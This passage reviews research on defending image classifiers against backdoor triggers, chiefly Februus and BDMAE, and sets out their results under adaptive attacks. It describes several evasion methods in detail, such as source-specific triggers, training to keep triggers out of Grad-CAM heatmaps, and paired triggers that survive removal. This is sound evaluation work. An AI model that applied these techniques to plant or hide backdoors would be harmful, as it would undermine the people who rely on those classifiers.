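Carlini and colleagues also call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is only effective if no attack can get past it, and no set of experiments can show that. Designers can at best attack their own system as hard as possible and fail. Even then, they may fail because of a mistake in the attack that someone else could correct. By 2019, other researchers had quickly shown that most proposed defences against adversarial examples were wrong. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers re-examined thirteen defences whose designers had already evaluated them. They read each paper and its source code for reasons the defence might still fail, then developed their own attacks on it.

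Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025 and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker (roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). They add that including an adaptive attacker does not by itself prove that a defence works. The attack also has to be designed to defeat the defence being tested, and several of the attacks on Februus were designed to defeat other defences.

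### Several triggers in one classifier

Three of the tests used the face classifier, which Doan and colleagues considered their most complex task. The accuracies in the table come from the earlier version of the paper.

| Attack | Attack success without Februus | Attack success with Februus | Triggered accuracy with Februus | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
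| Two triggers, one target | 100% | 0.01% | 91.28% | 91.87% | 90.56% |
| Different triggers, different targets | 100% | 0.04% | 91.80% | 91.87% | 91.02% |
| Source-specific trigger, 50 of 170 people | 97.95% | 15.24% | 83.61% | 90.72% | 89.60% |

In the test with two triggers and one target, either trigger made the classifier identify a face as the same person. The designers' illustrations show one image with two copies of the same sticker and another with two different stickers. If they counted all 12,322 test faces, an attack success rate of 0.01% corresponds to a single image.

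When each trigger had its own target, a British flag sticker made the network classify anyone as a female singer, and a Vietnamese flag made it classify anyone as the critic A. A. Gill. The 0.04% is an average over the triggers. Februus works without information about how many triggers or targets there are, because Grad-CAM highlights the regions behind whichever class the network predicted for each image.

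Doan and colleagues describe the test with one target as an adaptive attack on defences designed for a single trigger, such as *Neural Cleanse*, whose search can go wrong when two patterns lead to the same class. The two tests show that Februus avoids this weakness. They are weak tests of Februus itself, however, because training a network to respond to a second sticker does not make the first one harder to find.

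Accuracy on clean faces fell more than in the main experiment, as it did for the face classifier with the larger trigger, and probably for the same reasons. It fell by 1.31 points in one test and 0.85 in the other, or about 161 and 105 extra errors. Both losses are within the 2% limit.

### A trigger that works on only fifty people

The most successful attack on Februus used a source-specific trigger. Doan and colleagues picked 50 of the 170 people at random and trained the classifier to respond to the trigger only in pictures of those 50. They took the idea from the *Neural Cleanse* paper and believe they were the first to measure such an attack.

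A trigger meant for 50 people is hard for detectors such as SentiNet to catch, because they check whether a pattern works on most images and this trigger will have no effect on many of them.

Februus reduced attack success from 97.95% to 15.24%. About one attempt in seven still worked, compared with almost none in the other face tests.

The likely reason is that the classifier now needs two pieces of evidence for the target class, the trigger and the face of one of the 50 people. Both can show up in the heatmap. Suppose the heat is 3 at the eyes and 2 at the sticker (invented numbers). After scaling, the eyes are at 1 and the sticker is at 0.67. With a removal threshold of 0.7, Februus cuts out the eyes and leaves the sticker. If the generator then paints the eyes back well, the picture again contains both pieces of evidence and the attack works. A threshold of 0.6 would remove both the eyes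 and the sticker.

This also explains why the designers say they could have reduced the remaining 15% further only by sacrificing the classifier's performance, a choice they leave to the defender. The source-specific test had already lowered clean accuracy by 1.12 points, more than half of the 2% loss allowed, and lowering the threshold by another 0.1 may have exceeded that limit.

However, a defender who calibrates on clean images can't tell a source-specific backdoor from an ordinary one, and so has no particular reason to accept a larger loss of clean accuracy. Each further point lost would mean about 123 more misidentified faces in a test set of this size, in return for protection against an attack that may never happen.

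The danger of a 15% success rate depends on how the successes are distributed across people. If each attempt at a door scanner had an independent 15.24% chance of success, an attacker would have a 56% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. But attempts by the same person are probably not independent. The same average could also arise if seven or eight of the 50 people got through every time and the others never did. The defence would do little to stop an attacker who was one of those seven or eight. Results for each person would settle this without new experiments.

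The triggered accuracy of 83.61% is also hard to interpret. Added to the 15.24%, it leaves only 1.15% of images for all other mistakes, yet this classifier gets 9.28% of clean faces wrong even without Februus. The two percentages therefore probably refer to different sets of images, unless the 50 people in the group happened to be much easier to recognise than average. If the accuracy covers all 170 people, and the 120 outside the group did as well as on clean images, Februus restored the right name for only about 69% of the triggered pictures of the 50.

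Doan and colleagues point out that the trigger also worked on people outside the group, in up to 17.7% of cases, and suggest that a defender could exploit this weakness by analysing which classes are misclassified as which. That would help only if someone saw the trigger on people outside the group. The attacker decides who wears the sticker and has no reason to let those 120 people try it, and the defender has no triggered images to analyse. The 17.7% also comes from a single training run, and another attacker's backdoor might work on outsiders less often.

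A customer might also have noticed that the backdoored classifier was less accurate on clean images. Without Februus, its accuracy was 90.72%, against 91.84% for an honestly trained classifier. As with the bomb trigger in *BadNets*, the customer would need an honestly trained network for comparison to notice the loss.

Februus prevented most of these attacks without any change to its method, and its designers built it for input-agnostic triggers, so the result does not contradict their main claim. But the result limits the claim that Februus withstands the advanced variants, because one attack in seven succeeded, which is far too many for a security defense.

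### Moving the trigger

A defence that relies on the trigger being in one place would fail if the attacker moved it. Doan and colleagues say that *Neural Cleanse* has this kind of trouble. They tested Februus by moving and enlarging a sticker on a man whom the classifier mistakes for the female singer. In their pictures, the hot region of the heatmap moves with the sticker and also marks the larger version. Other examples show a star-shaped tattoo on a face.

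These are individual examples, with no count of how often the heatmap found the moved trigger or how often the attack worked from each position. The outcome is plausible because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, so if the classifier still responds to the sticker in its new place, the features behind that response should appear there too. Position can still matter, because a sticker over the eyes hides evidence that the classifier needs, and even removing it perfectly may not bring back the right name. To get a rate, a tester would stamp the trigger on the whole test set at a range of positions and report attack success and triggered accuracy for each.

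### Training the classifier to hide the trigger

The Februus threat model gives the attacker full control of training, so an attacker can also try to influence the heatmaps. The designers' test of this attack is their most important, because the whole system depends on the heatmaps and the attack stays within the threat model.

Doan and colleagues attacked Februus on the Belgian traffic signs by training the backdoored classifier with an added penalty meant to keep the trigger out of the heatmap. As they increased the penalty, both accuracy and attack success fell, and the classifier's confidence in its predictions dropped below 20%.

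In this network, keeping the backdoor working should conflict somewhat with keeping heat off the trigger. The heatmap of a ResNet18 splits the class score among the positions, so a trigger with no heat at its own position adds nothing to the target's score from there. To keep the backdoor working, the network has to learn to raise the target's score from elsewhere in the picture, which is harder than learning to respond directly to the sticker.

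The attack is harder but not impossible, because each cell of the last layer in a standard ResNet18 can depend on a region of 435×435 pixels, larger than the 224×224 pictures. A cell far from the sticker can therefore still react to it. Whether training finds such a solution depends on the penalty, the data and the length of training, and the designers tested only one kind of penalty on one dataset. That dataset is the smallest of their four, so an extra demand on the network may have reduced accuracy more there than it would have on faces.

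Another experiment suggests that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) added a term to the training objective that pushed the classifier's input gradients towards a meaningless patch in the top left corner of each picture. Accuracy was the same as with ordinary training. Grad-CAM heatmaps also became uninterpretable, although the term did not target them. The classifiers had no backdoor, and hiding a trigger while keeping it effective is harder than making every heatmap uninterpretable. Still, an uninterpretable heatmap is a serious problem for Februus, which removes the region that the heatmap highlights. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that backdoored models trained to show harmless heatmaps fooled Februus.

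The designers' result shows only that their own penalty failed, and another might still work. The result would have been stronger if they had first tried the penalty on a deliberately weak model, where it ought to succeed, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for new attacks. For example, they could have checked whether the penalty can move the heatmap of any classifier without ruining its accuracy. If it can't, the penalty may be a poor tool, and we learn little from the experiment about what a better one could do. An attacker can also try many approaches and needs only one to work. If ten independent approaches each had a 10% chance, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time.

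The fall in accuracy protects the defender more than the fall in confidence. A customer checks accuracy before accepting a model, so they would reject one whose backdoor greatly reduced it. A customer who only counts correct labels never sees the fall in confidence. With 62 classes, an even spread would give each class a probability of 1.6%, so a class at 19% can be well ahead of the others. The classifier then outputs its label just as it would at 99%, and Februus does not check the probability.

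Low confidence helps defenders only if they monitor it. Before installing the model, they could easily check its probabilities on the clean test set, which would reveal the problem if confidence is low there too. Monitoring confidence during use is harder, because a dirty or distant sign can also lower it. The defender must then decide what to do with a doubtful image, and Februus was supposed to make rejecting it unnecessary.

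### Noise over the whole image

An attacker can also try to mislead Grad-CAM by altering the picture. Chou and colleagues had already shown in their SentiNet paper that this is possible in principle. Because Grad-CAM is differentiable, they could calculate how each pixel affects the heatmap and find noise that, spread over the whole picture, produced almost any heatmap they wanted. Noise confined to one region changed the heatmap only near that region.

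Doan and colleagues used the same approach on a face with a trigger and could direct the heatmap to a region of their choice. In the earlier version of the paper, they argued only that the added noise might stop the trigger from working. In their later test, noise strong enough to mislead Grad-CAM also disabled the trigger, so the sticker had no effect even though Februus cut out the wrong region.

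This result is reassuring about the noise the designers tried. As the paper describes it, the search for that noise aimed only to change the heatmap and did not try to preserve the trigger. The damage to the trigger may be a side effect of this particular search, and one test cannot show that changing the heatmap always damages the trigger.

The designers' other argument is stronger. Their threat model covers objects placed in a scene, and a person with a sticker can't adjust every pixel that a car's camera records. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model can be useful research but does not break the defence. A physical attacker could print a noisy pattern on the sticker itself, but according to Chou and colleagues' result, that would affect the heatmap only around the sticker, in the area that Februus should be cutting out anyway.

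The argument does not hold where pictures arrive as files, such as a photograph uploaded for an identity check, because the sender controls every pixel. But a sender with that much control may not need a backdoor, since carefully chosen noise can also make a classifier that has no backdoor give the wrong answer. Februus was not designed to stop that kind of attack.

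## Tests of Februus by other research groups

At least three other groups have run Februus on backdoored classifiers that they trained themselves. One wanted to show that its new attack gets past existing defences, another was proposing a rival defence, and Ali and colleagues were proposing both an attack and a defence. All three therefore had a reason to report weak results for Februus, whose designers had the opposite incentive.

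Februus's designers released trained generators for the original tasks but no training code, so two of the groups tested Februus only on datasets that already had a generator.

### Triggers that change from picture to picture

Salem, Wen and colleagues (*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, 2020) backdoored classifiers with small square triggers whose pattern and position vary. In the simplest version, each triggered picture gets a new square of random pixels in one of a few allowed positions. In another, a small network generates the squares and is trained with the classifier, so it learns patterns the classifier picks up easily. In a third, the network also receives the target class as input, so each class gets its own kind of square.

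On CIFAR10, these classifiers scored about 92% on clean photographs, against 92.4% for a network without a backdoor, and almost every attack worked. With Februus in place, the attack still worked on about 80.5% of photographs with random squares, 81.7% with generated squares and 72% with class-specific squares. The paper gives a success rate of 0.25% for a fixed trigger.

That last number equals the designers' own CIFAR10 result to two decimal places, so Salem and colleagues probably copied it instead of measuring it. The designers used a small eight-layer network, while Salem and colleagues used the nineteen-layer VGG-19 in their CIFAR10 experiments. A fair comparison needs a result for a fixed square trigger on VGG-19, which the paper does not report. The paper also omits the removal threshold used in the Februus test and the accuracy on clean photographs. A lower threshold might have stopped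 more attacks, but these figures are not enough to tell whether it would have, or how much it would have reduced accuracy on clean photographs.

Salem and colleagues drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for all three versions and found that the classifiers focused mainly on the trigger when there was one. This makes the result puzzling, because the attack should have failed if Februus cut out the squares.

One possible explanation is that the hole was too small and left part of the square behind. A classifier trained to respond to thousands of different squares may also respond to a fragment. Another is that the fill itself set off the backdoor. With a fixed trigger, the generator would have to produce one particular pattern by accident. With random squares, the classifier has learned to associate almost any odd patch in certain positions with the target class, and a blurry or noisy fill is an odd patch.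 A tester could distinguish between these explanations by filling the hole with the original pixels from the clean image. If the attack then failed, the generated fill would be the cause.

Much cruder defences did about as well as Februus on the class-specific squares. Salem and colleagues padded each picture with four black pixels on every side and cropped it back to its original size at a random position. This cut attack success to about 73.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. On random squares, Februus did somewhat better than cropping, with attack success of 80.5% against 89.2%.

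An attacker can also try again with a new square. If each of two attempts independently had a 72% chance of success, at least one would succeed 92% of the time.

The squares are less dangerous as stickers than in uploaded files, where an attacker can place them exactly. Salem and colleagues say an attacker could print them, but the classifiers learned only a limited set of positions. The attack worked with four, eight and sixteen positions, but when the researchers allowed any position, both clean accuracy and attack success dropped significantly. A sticker's position in a camera picture depends on distance and angle, so an attacker would struggle to hit one of sixteen positions.

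### A trigger that hides behind another trigger

Ali and colleagues attacked the heatmap more directly. They altered 600 of the 60,000 training pictures in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale 28×28-pixel pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their attacker is weaker than the one in the Februus threat model because it can only add bad examples to the training data and has no control over the training itself.

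Ali and colleagues began with a single trigger and softened labels. A softened label gives a triggered picture's target class, such as "sneaker", a probability of, say, 0.4 rather than 1, and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes, about 0.067 each. The classifier still picks "sneaker", but with less confidence, which hides the attack from defences that look for unusually confident predictions. Grad-CAM can still find the trigger, because the trigger still decides the label. They expected Februus to remove the trigger and show an example in which it does, but they don't report how often it succeeds.

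Their other attack uses two triggers, A and B. The classifier learns from the training pictures that A means "sneaker", B means "trousers", and both together mean "sneaker". The attacker then puts both on a picture of a dress.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that trigger A adds 6 to the score for "sneaker", trigger B adds 4 to the score for "trousers", and the dress itself scores 2. The classifier labels the picture "sneaker", and Grad-CAM highlights A because A raised that score. B adds nothing to the "sneaker" score, or lowers it, so Grad-CAM doesn't highlight B and it stays in the picture. Februus cuts out A and the generator fills the hole. The removal step has worked as designed, but the classifier now labels the picture "trousers" because of B, and the attacker chose that label too.

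SentiNet's heatmaps for other proposed classes might reveal trigger B, but Februus dropped that step. Februus's designers tested two triggers with separate targets, and Februus stopped almost all the attacks. By their description, though, the classifier in that test had no special rule for images containing both triggers.

Ali and colleagues say in their abstract that 91.2% of attacks succeeded against Februus, while their introduction says "above 80%". The attack worked best with softened labels. It is unclear what counts as a success in the 91.2% figure, because their chart plots the success rates for "sneaker" and "trousers" both separately and as a sum. If the figure is the sum, a picture that Februus had ruined would still count as a success whenever the classifier chose either class, which random guessing among ten classes would do about one time in five. That could inflate the figure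 but could not by itself produce a rate of 80% or 90%. Ali and colleagues also do not say which generator they used for Fashion-MNIST, which was not one of the four tasks used by Februus's designers, or how accurate the classifier was on clean pictures after the repair.

A defender could run Februus a second time on the repaired picture. The heatmap for "trousers" should then mark B. But this would also cut a second hole in every clean picture, and an attacker could add a third trigger.

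### The same defence on other networks

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest tests of the three. They poisoned 10% of the training pictures, as Doan and colleagues did, and used the generators that the designers had released. Their results are averages over 14 training runs for small pictures and six for faces. The triggers were white or coloured squares one to three pixels wide on small pictures, and five icons of 15×15 pixels on faces.

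The table shows their results with the two heatmap methods they used in place of Grad-CAM. Without a defence, between 98.6% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. The CIFAR10 rows come from a comparison of network types. The clean accuracies marked "about" are averages of the results for individual triggers.

| Task and network | Heatmap | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered accuracy after | Attack success after |
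|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | XGrad-CAM | 92.8% | 91.0% | 83.9% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | Grad-CAM++ | 92.8% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 6.1% |
| German signs, ResNet18 | XGrad-CAM | 98.5% | about 65% | 50.9% | 38.0% |
| German signs, ResNet18 | Grad-CAM++ | 98.5% | about 59% | 73.9% | 14.6% |
| Faces, ResNet50 | XGrad-CAM | 95.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 5.8% |
| Faces, ResNet50 | Grad-CAM++ | 95.5% | 63.1% | 89.4% | 5.9% |

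No row of the table comes close to the results reported by Februus's designers, in which attack success was at most 0.25% and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.65 points. In the best case, CIFAR10 with XGrad-CAM, accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 points, but one attack in nine succeeded.

On CIFAR10, the choice of network explains much of the difference. When Sun and colleagues used the small network from the original experiments, the classifier labelled 90.0% of triggered photographs correctly with XGrad-CAM and 91.2% with Grad-CAM++, compared with the 90.08% the designers had reported. Attack success was 2.7% and 1.5% respectively, higher than the designers' 0.25% but still low. The triggers were much smaller than the designers' 8×8-pixel flower. This agreement is good evidence for the original CIFAR10 result because Sun and colleagues were promoting a competing method.

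On VGG-16, a deeper network, accuracy on triggered photographs was 45.7% with XGrad-CAM and 77.5% with Grad-CAM++, compared with 89.8% on clean photographs without a defence. Februus can therefore fail on more than half of triggered photographs even when the trigger never changes.

Results were worst on the German signs, and the small size of the triggers is one likely reason. A 3×3-pixel square covers less than 1% of a 32×32 picture and is far smaller than one cell of a coarse heatmap. The trigger's colour also made a large difference. With XGrad-CAM and a threshold of 0.6, the attack succeeded on 4.3% of signs with a coloured 3×3 square and on 66.2% of signs with a white one. White is common on traffic signs, so the heatmap may highlight other parts of the sign as well as a white square, though Sun and colleagues do not test this.

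A simple blur did much better on the signs. The stronger of the two blurs tested left 97.7% of clean signs and 94.9% of triggered signs correctly classified, probably because blurring a few pixels is enough to destroy a tiny trigger. Blurring is not a general substitute, though. It cut clean accuracy to 63.6% on CIFAR10, and it left only 10.4% of triggered faces correctly identified because a 15×15 icon survives a light blur.

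The XGrad-CAM averages for German signs do not seem to follow the selection rule that Sun and colleagues describe, which picks the threshold with the highest mean of clean and triggered accuracy. For a one-pixel coloured trigger, a threshold of 0.6 gave 73.0% clean and 29.1% triggered accuracy, while 0.7 gave 85.2% and 22.9%, so the rule favours 0.7. But the published triggered accuracy of 50.9% over all six triggers is the mean of the results at 0.6, including for this trigger. Following the rule would have given averages of about 74% clean accuracy, 45% triggered accuracy and 48% attack success. Februus would then have caused fewer errors on clean signs and stopped fewer attacks, but its results would still have been far from the 95.13% accuracy and 0.00% attack success that its designers reported.

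### Clean faces: a loss of 0.07 points or 30 points

The results differ most on clean faces, where Februus lowered accuracy by 0.07 points in its designers' tests and by 30 points in tests by Sun and colleagues. With the larger drop, an office door scanner would fail to recognise about one employee in three.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. Sun and colleagues trained separate classifiers for the five icons, and all of them had clean accuracy between 64.6% and 67.5% with XGrad-CAM.

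The network explains part of the gap, because Sun and colleagues also tested VGG-16, the type that the designers had used for faces:

| Tester | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doan and colleagues | VGG-16 | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.76% | 0.00% |
| Sun and colleagues, XGrad-CAM | VGG-16 | 91.5% | 81.3% | 75.6% | 17.7% |
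| Sun and colleagues, XGrad-CAM | ResNet50 | 95.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 5.8% |

The two VGG-16 classifiers start from nearly the same accuracy, but one loses 0.07 points and the other 10.2. Switching from ResNet50 to VGG-16 removes about two thirds of the loss, and the remaining ten points must have another cause. More attacks succeeded on VGG-16, however, so neither network is better on both measures.

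The heatmap method is an unlikely explanation for the ResNet50 results. The two replacements gave similar results (65.5% and 63.1%), and XGrad-CAM should match the original Grad-CAM on ResNet50 if the heatmap comes from the last convolutional layer. XGrad-CAM differs from Grad-CAM only in how it averages the gradients, giving more weight to positions where the feature map is active. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, as in ResNet18, the gradient is the same at every position of a map, so the two averages are equal. However, Sun and colleagues searched for the best layer in each network, and this equality does not hold for earlier layers. The two methods can also differ on VGG-16 because it has several fully connected layers.

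The threshold could matter much more. On German signs, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 with XGrad-CAM lifted clean accuracy by 20 to 31 points for the one-pixel coloured and two-pixel white triggers. If Sun and colleagues also used 0.6 for faces where their rule would have picked a higher value, part of the 30 points comes from that choice. The designers' 2% rule would have prevented a fall to 65.5%, though more triggers would probably have survived. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether any threshold gives good results on both clean and triggered faces, and less about how much accuracy Februus must lose. Sun and colleagues publish only their selected results for faces, so their figures do not show whether a threshold above 0.8 would work for both.

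The generator is the remaining possible cause, since it was trained on the designers' 170 people. Sun and colleagues write that they used "170 randomly selected classes following" the original paper, which could mean the same people or a new draw by the same method. With more than 9,000 people in the collection, a new draw would share about three people with the original. The generator would then be filling in eyes and mouths for people who were mostly absent from its training data. The photograph and traffic-sign tests do not have this problem, because every research group uses the same classes.

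The results on triggered faces show that the location of the hole matters most. With two of the icons, ResNet50 recognised 95.0% and 94.8% of triggered faces after the repair, almost as many as the 95.6% of clean faces it recognised with no defence. With the same generator and network, the repair lowered accuracy on clean faces by 30 points. The designers' tests on signs showed the same pattern with a gap of less than two points, and the cause is probably the same. When an image has no trigger, the hole falls on the evidence for the label.

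The 5.8% attack success rate on ResNet50 is an average over five icons. One icon succeeded 28.6% of the time, and the other four averaged less than 0.2%. An attacker who can test several icons in advance would pick the one that works best.

### Curves, corners and faint noise

Sun and colleagues also ran attacks that go beyond one fixed square:

- The input-aware attack draws a different trigger for each picture. On CIFAR10 these are irregular coloured curves, often in several pieces.
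- The label-consistent attack puts the trigger only on training pictures that already belong to the target class and distorts them, so that the trigger is the easiest thing to learn. The labels stay correct, and a person who checks the training data sees nothing wrong. The trigger is a small checkerboard in each of the four corners.
- The blended attack mixes a 15×15-pixel square of random noise so faintly into the lower right corner that people can't see it.

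| Attack | Attack success before | Triggered accuracy, XGrad-CAM | Triggered accuracy, Grad-CAM++ | Attack success, XGrad-CAM | Attack success, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, CIFAR10 | 98.4% | 29.9% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 35.9% |
| Label-consistent, CIFAR10 | 99.5% | 63.7% | 85.7% | 33.9% | 10.4% |
| Blended, faces | 98.1% | 74.6% | 72.5% | 21.4% | 23.6% |

Against the label-consistent attack, Grad-CAM++ protected better than XGrad-CAM but lowered clean accuracy more. Clean accuracy was 94.5% with no defence, 92.6% with XGrad-CAM and 83.3% with Grad-CAM++.

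Februus stopped more than three quarters of the blended attacks, which used an invisible trigger in a corner of the picture. This result qualifies the argument by Ali and colleagues that Februus is impractical against invisible triggers because such triggers span the whole picture. A trigger's spread seems to matter more than its visibility, at least when the network responds to it strongly.

The input-aware results supply the comparison that Salem and colleagues left out, and they show that sample-specific triggers can defeat Februus on photographs. When the trigger was a fixed square, Februus restored the right label on 87.0% of CIFAR10 photographs using XGrad-CAM and 91.0% using Grad-CAM++. On the same type of network, with a different curve on each photograph, the figures fell to 29.9% and 55.8%.

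The input-aware attack, whose trigger changes from picture to picture, succeeded on 24.8% of German traffic signs when Februus used XGrad-CAM and 12.2% when it used Grad-CAM++, compared with 38.0% and 14.6% for fixed squares. The changing triggers on signs were patches of colour instead of thin curves. Februus draws a new heatmap for every picture, so a change of pattern alone shouldn't affect removal. But a curve in several pieces crosses many cells of the heatmap, and any cell below the threshold leaves a piece behind.

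This makes the 72% to 82% success rates in the tests by Salem and colleagues harder to explain by the changing patterns alone, since their triggers were compact squares. Some of the failure may come from the VGG-19 network, since Februus did badly on VGG-16 with fixed triggers. More of it may come from the inpainting, because a classifier trained on random squares can respond to a poor repair as if it were another trigger, while one trained on coloured patches may respond to fewer patterns. Running Februus on a VGG-19 classifier with one fixed square would show how much of the failure comes from the network.

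## Masked autoencoders and diffusion models in place of the GAN

Februus needs a generator trained for each dataset and a classifier whose gradients the defender can compute. Later systems avoid both requirements. They fill holes with a public generator pretrained on a large, general collection of photographs, and they locate the trigger by altering the picture and checking whether the predicted label changes. A customer of a cloud service that returns only labels could therefore repair pictures before submitting them. But the customer has to trust whoever released the generator, whereas in the Februus threat model the defender trains it.

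### How BDMAE locates a trigger

Sun and colleagues' rival defence is BDMAE (Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder). "Blind" means the defender does not know whether the classifier has a backdoor or whether a picture carries a trigger. For each picture, the classifier returns a label without a probability.

A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild pictures from a small share of their patches. BDMAE uses a public one, trained on ImageNet, without any further training. It resizes each picture to 224×224 pixels, which the network treats as a 14×14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. Then it works in four steps:

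1. Hide a random 75% of the patches (147 of 196) and let the network rebuild them. Do this 25 times with different masks, in five rounds of five, and record the classifier's label for each rebuilt picture.
2. Give every patch two scores. The image score is high where the rebuilt picture differs from the original. The label score is high if the label tends to change when that patch is hidden.
3. Refine each score with ten more masks, which favour high-scoring patches that touch one another, because most triggers are in one piece.
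4. Average the two scores, rebuild the patches above each of five thresholds from 0.6 down to 0.4, and blend the five results into one picture for the final prediction.

The mask can cover three quarters of the image because the autoencoder usually recovers the general content from the remaining quarter. A sticker is unrelated to the rest of the picture, so when a mask hides the whole sticker, the network is unlikely to paint it back.

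Within each round, the five masks together hide every patch at least once, so BDMAE can assemble a complete picture $\tilde x_o$ from rebuilt patches alone. It compares this picture with the original $x$ using SSIM, the structural similarity index, which equals 1 where two pictures match in a small window and falls to 0 or below where they don't. Let $m_j$ be the $j$-th mask, with 1 for each hidden patch, $\hat y_j$ the label of the picture rebuilt from it, and $\hat y$ the label of the original. The scores are

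$$S^{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{o=1}^{5}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\tilde x_o)\big),\qquad S^{\text{label}}=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25}m_j\,\mathbb{I}\big[\hat y_j\neq\hat y\big]$$

with the image score shrunk to the 14×14 grid.

Suppose a trigger fits inside one patch, and the label changes exactly when that patch is hidden. This happens for 75% of the masks, so the trigger's patch has a label score of about 0.75. Any other patch is also hidden in about three quarters of those cases, so its score is about 0.56. The trigger stands out only slightly, and with only 25 masks the scores are noisy.

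Larger triggers are harder to detect with the label score. A 3×3-pixel square on a 32-pixel picture is 21 pixels wide after enlargement and touches between four and nine patches. If the backdoor responds to any visible fragment, the label changes only when a mask hides every patch the trigger touches. The probability that a given mask does so is 32% for four patches, 7.5% for nine and 1% for sixteen. With sixteen patches, none of the 25 masks would hide the whole trigger in about three cases out of four. The image score is weaker on small triggers, because a single odd pixel hardly affects the similarity of two pictures.

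Sun and colleagues confirmed that the image score works poorly against a tiny trigger. With a one-pixel coloured trigger on CIFAR10, 20.0% of attacks still succeeded when BDMAE used only the image score, compared with 0.5% when it used only the label score and 0.6% when it used both. With larger checkerboard triggers, the label score got worse instead.

### Refining the scores and blending the repairs

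The refinement step separates the trigger from its surroundings more clearly. BDMAE splits the highest-scoring patches into two halves, hides one half, rebuilds it with the autoencoder, and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, the scores of the hidden patches rise by 0.05 and the scores of the others fall by 0.05. If the label stays the same, the adjustments are reversed.

For a trigger that fits in one patch, this rule always raises the trigger's score. When the trigger is in the hidden half, the label changes and the scores in the hidden half rise. When it is in the other half, the label stays the same and the scores in that half rise. A harmless patch gains only when it is in the same half as the trigger, so its gains and losses roughly cancel. After ten rounds, the trigger's patch in the example would have risen from 0.75 to 1.25, while most others would still be near 0.56.

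The five thresholds replace the single removal threshold that Februus has to calibrate. BDMAE repaints patches that score above 0.6 in all five versions, and patches that score between 0.4 and 0.45 in only one. It then averages the repainted versions of each patch and keeps the original pixels where no version repainted them. It also raises all the thresholds if the lowest one would repaint more than 25% of the image, on the grounds that a trigger should not dominate an image. These settings were the same in every experiment, so a defender needs no labelled test images.

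Unlike Februus, BDMAE does not have to cut into every picture. If none of the 25 masks changes the label of a clean picture, its label scores are zero. Before refinement, a patch can then reach the lowest threshold of 0.4 only if its image score is at least 0.8, meaning that the similarity between the original and the rebuilt patch is 0.2 or less. Small pictures rarely contain such patches. In large ones, the windows that SSIM compares cover fine details and background that the autoencoder often rebuilds incorrectly, and the similarity can even be negative. BDMAE then repaints harmless parts of the picture.

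The method needs many more predictions than Februus. With the published settings, it makes 47 for each picture: one on the original, 25 on randomly masked versions, 20 on refined versions and one on the final repair. A customer who pays a cloud service per prediction would pay for 47 predictions instead of one. The method also runs the autoencoder about 50 times. Sun and colleagues report no running times.

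### Where BDMAE works and where it loses accuracy

The table gives results for the larger of two autoencoders, averaged over several small triggers. The three ImageNet subsets contain the first 10, 50 and 100 classes in alphabetical order.

| Task | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| German signs | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
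| Faces | 95.5% | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

BDMAE reduced attack success to about 1% on CIFAR10 and German traffic signs, 2.2% on faces and 3.9% on the ten ImageNet classes. On the first three tasks, it did better than Februus in the same tests, on both clean and triggered images.

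In the face experiments, BDMAE's autoencoder had not been trained on the 170 people that the classifier recognised, yet clean accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. A generator that has never seen a person can do little harm if it rarely has to repaint that person's eyes. BDMAE appears to gain more from choosing better regions to mask than from inpainting them better, although the experiments did not test its masks with the Februus generator, which would have separated the two effects.

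On the ImageNet subsets, clean accuracy dropped by up to 12.8 points. A larger set of classes probably contains more similar ones, so a slightly wrong texture is more likely to change the predicted label. Unfamiliar images cannot explain the drop, because the autoencoder was trained on ImageNet. The quality of the generator also mattered much more than on CIFAR10. With the smaller autoencoder, which has 12 encoder layers instead of 24, clean accuracy on the 50-class subset was 61.7%, 10.9 points lower than with the larger one. On CIFAR10 the gap was 0.2 points.

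The image score causes part of the loss, as the results for a 2×2-pixel coloured trigger on the 50 classes show:

| Scores used | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.8% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| Image score only | 71.7% | 35.8% | 52.9% |
| Label score only | 76.5% | 79.1% | 0.3% |
| Both | 72.7% | 78.3% | 0.5% |

The label score worked better alone than combined with the image score. A defender with labelled pictures could discover this and drop the image score. BDMAE assumes the defender has no labelled pictures, so it has to keep the combination, which works tolerably well everywhere.

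Triggered pictures again did better than clean ones on the two harder subsets, as German signs did with Februus, perhaps for the same reason.

The loss also affects customers whose classifier has no backdoor. When Sun and colleagues ran BDMAE on such classifiers, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84.2% to 72.5% on the 50 classes and from 82.7% to 69.8% on the 100 classes. Someone who installs the system as a precaution on such a task would make the classifier much less accurate to guard against an attack that may not exist.

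The results also depend on the network, even though the method uses only labels. On faces, clean accuracy fell by 6.0 points with a VGG-16 classifier, more than twice the loss with ResNet50.

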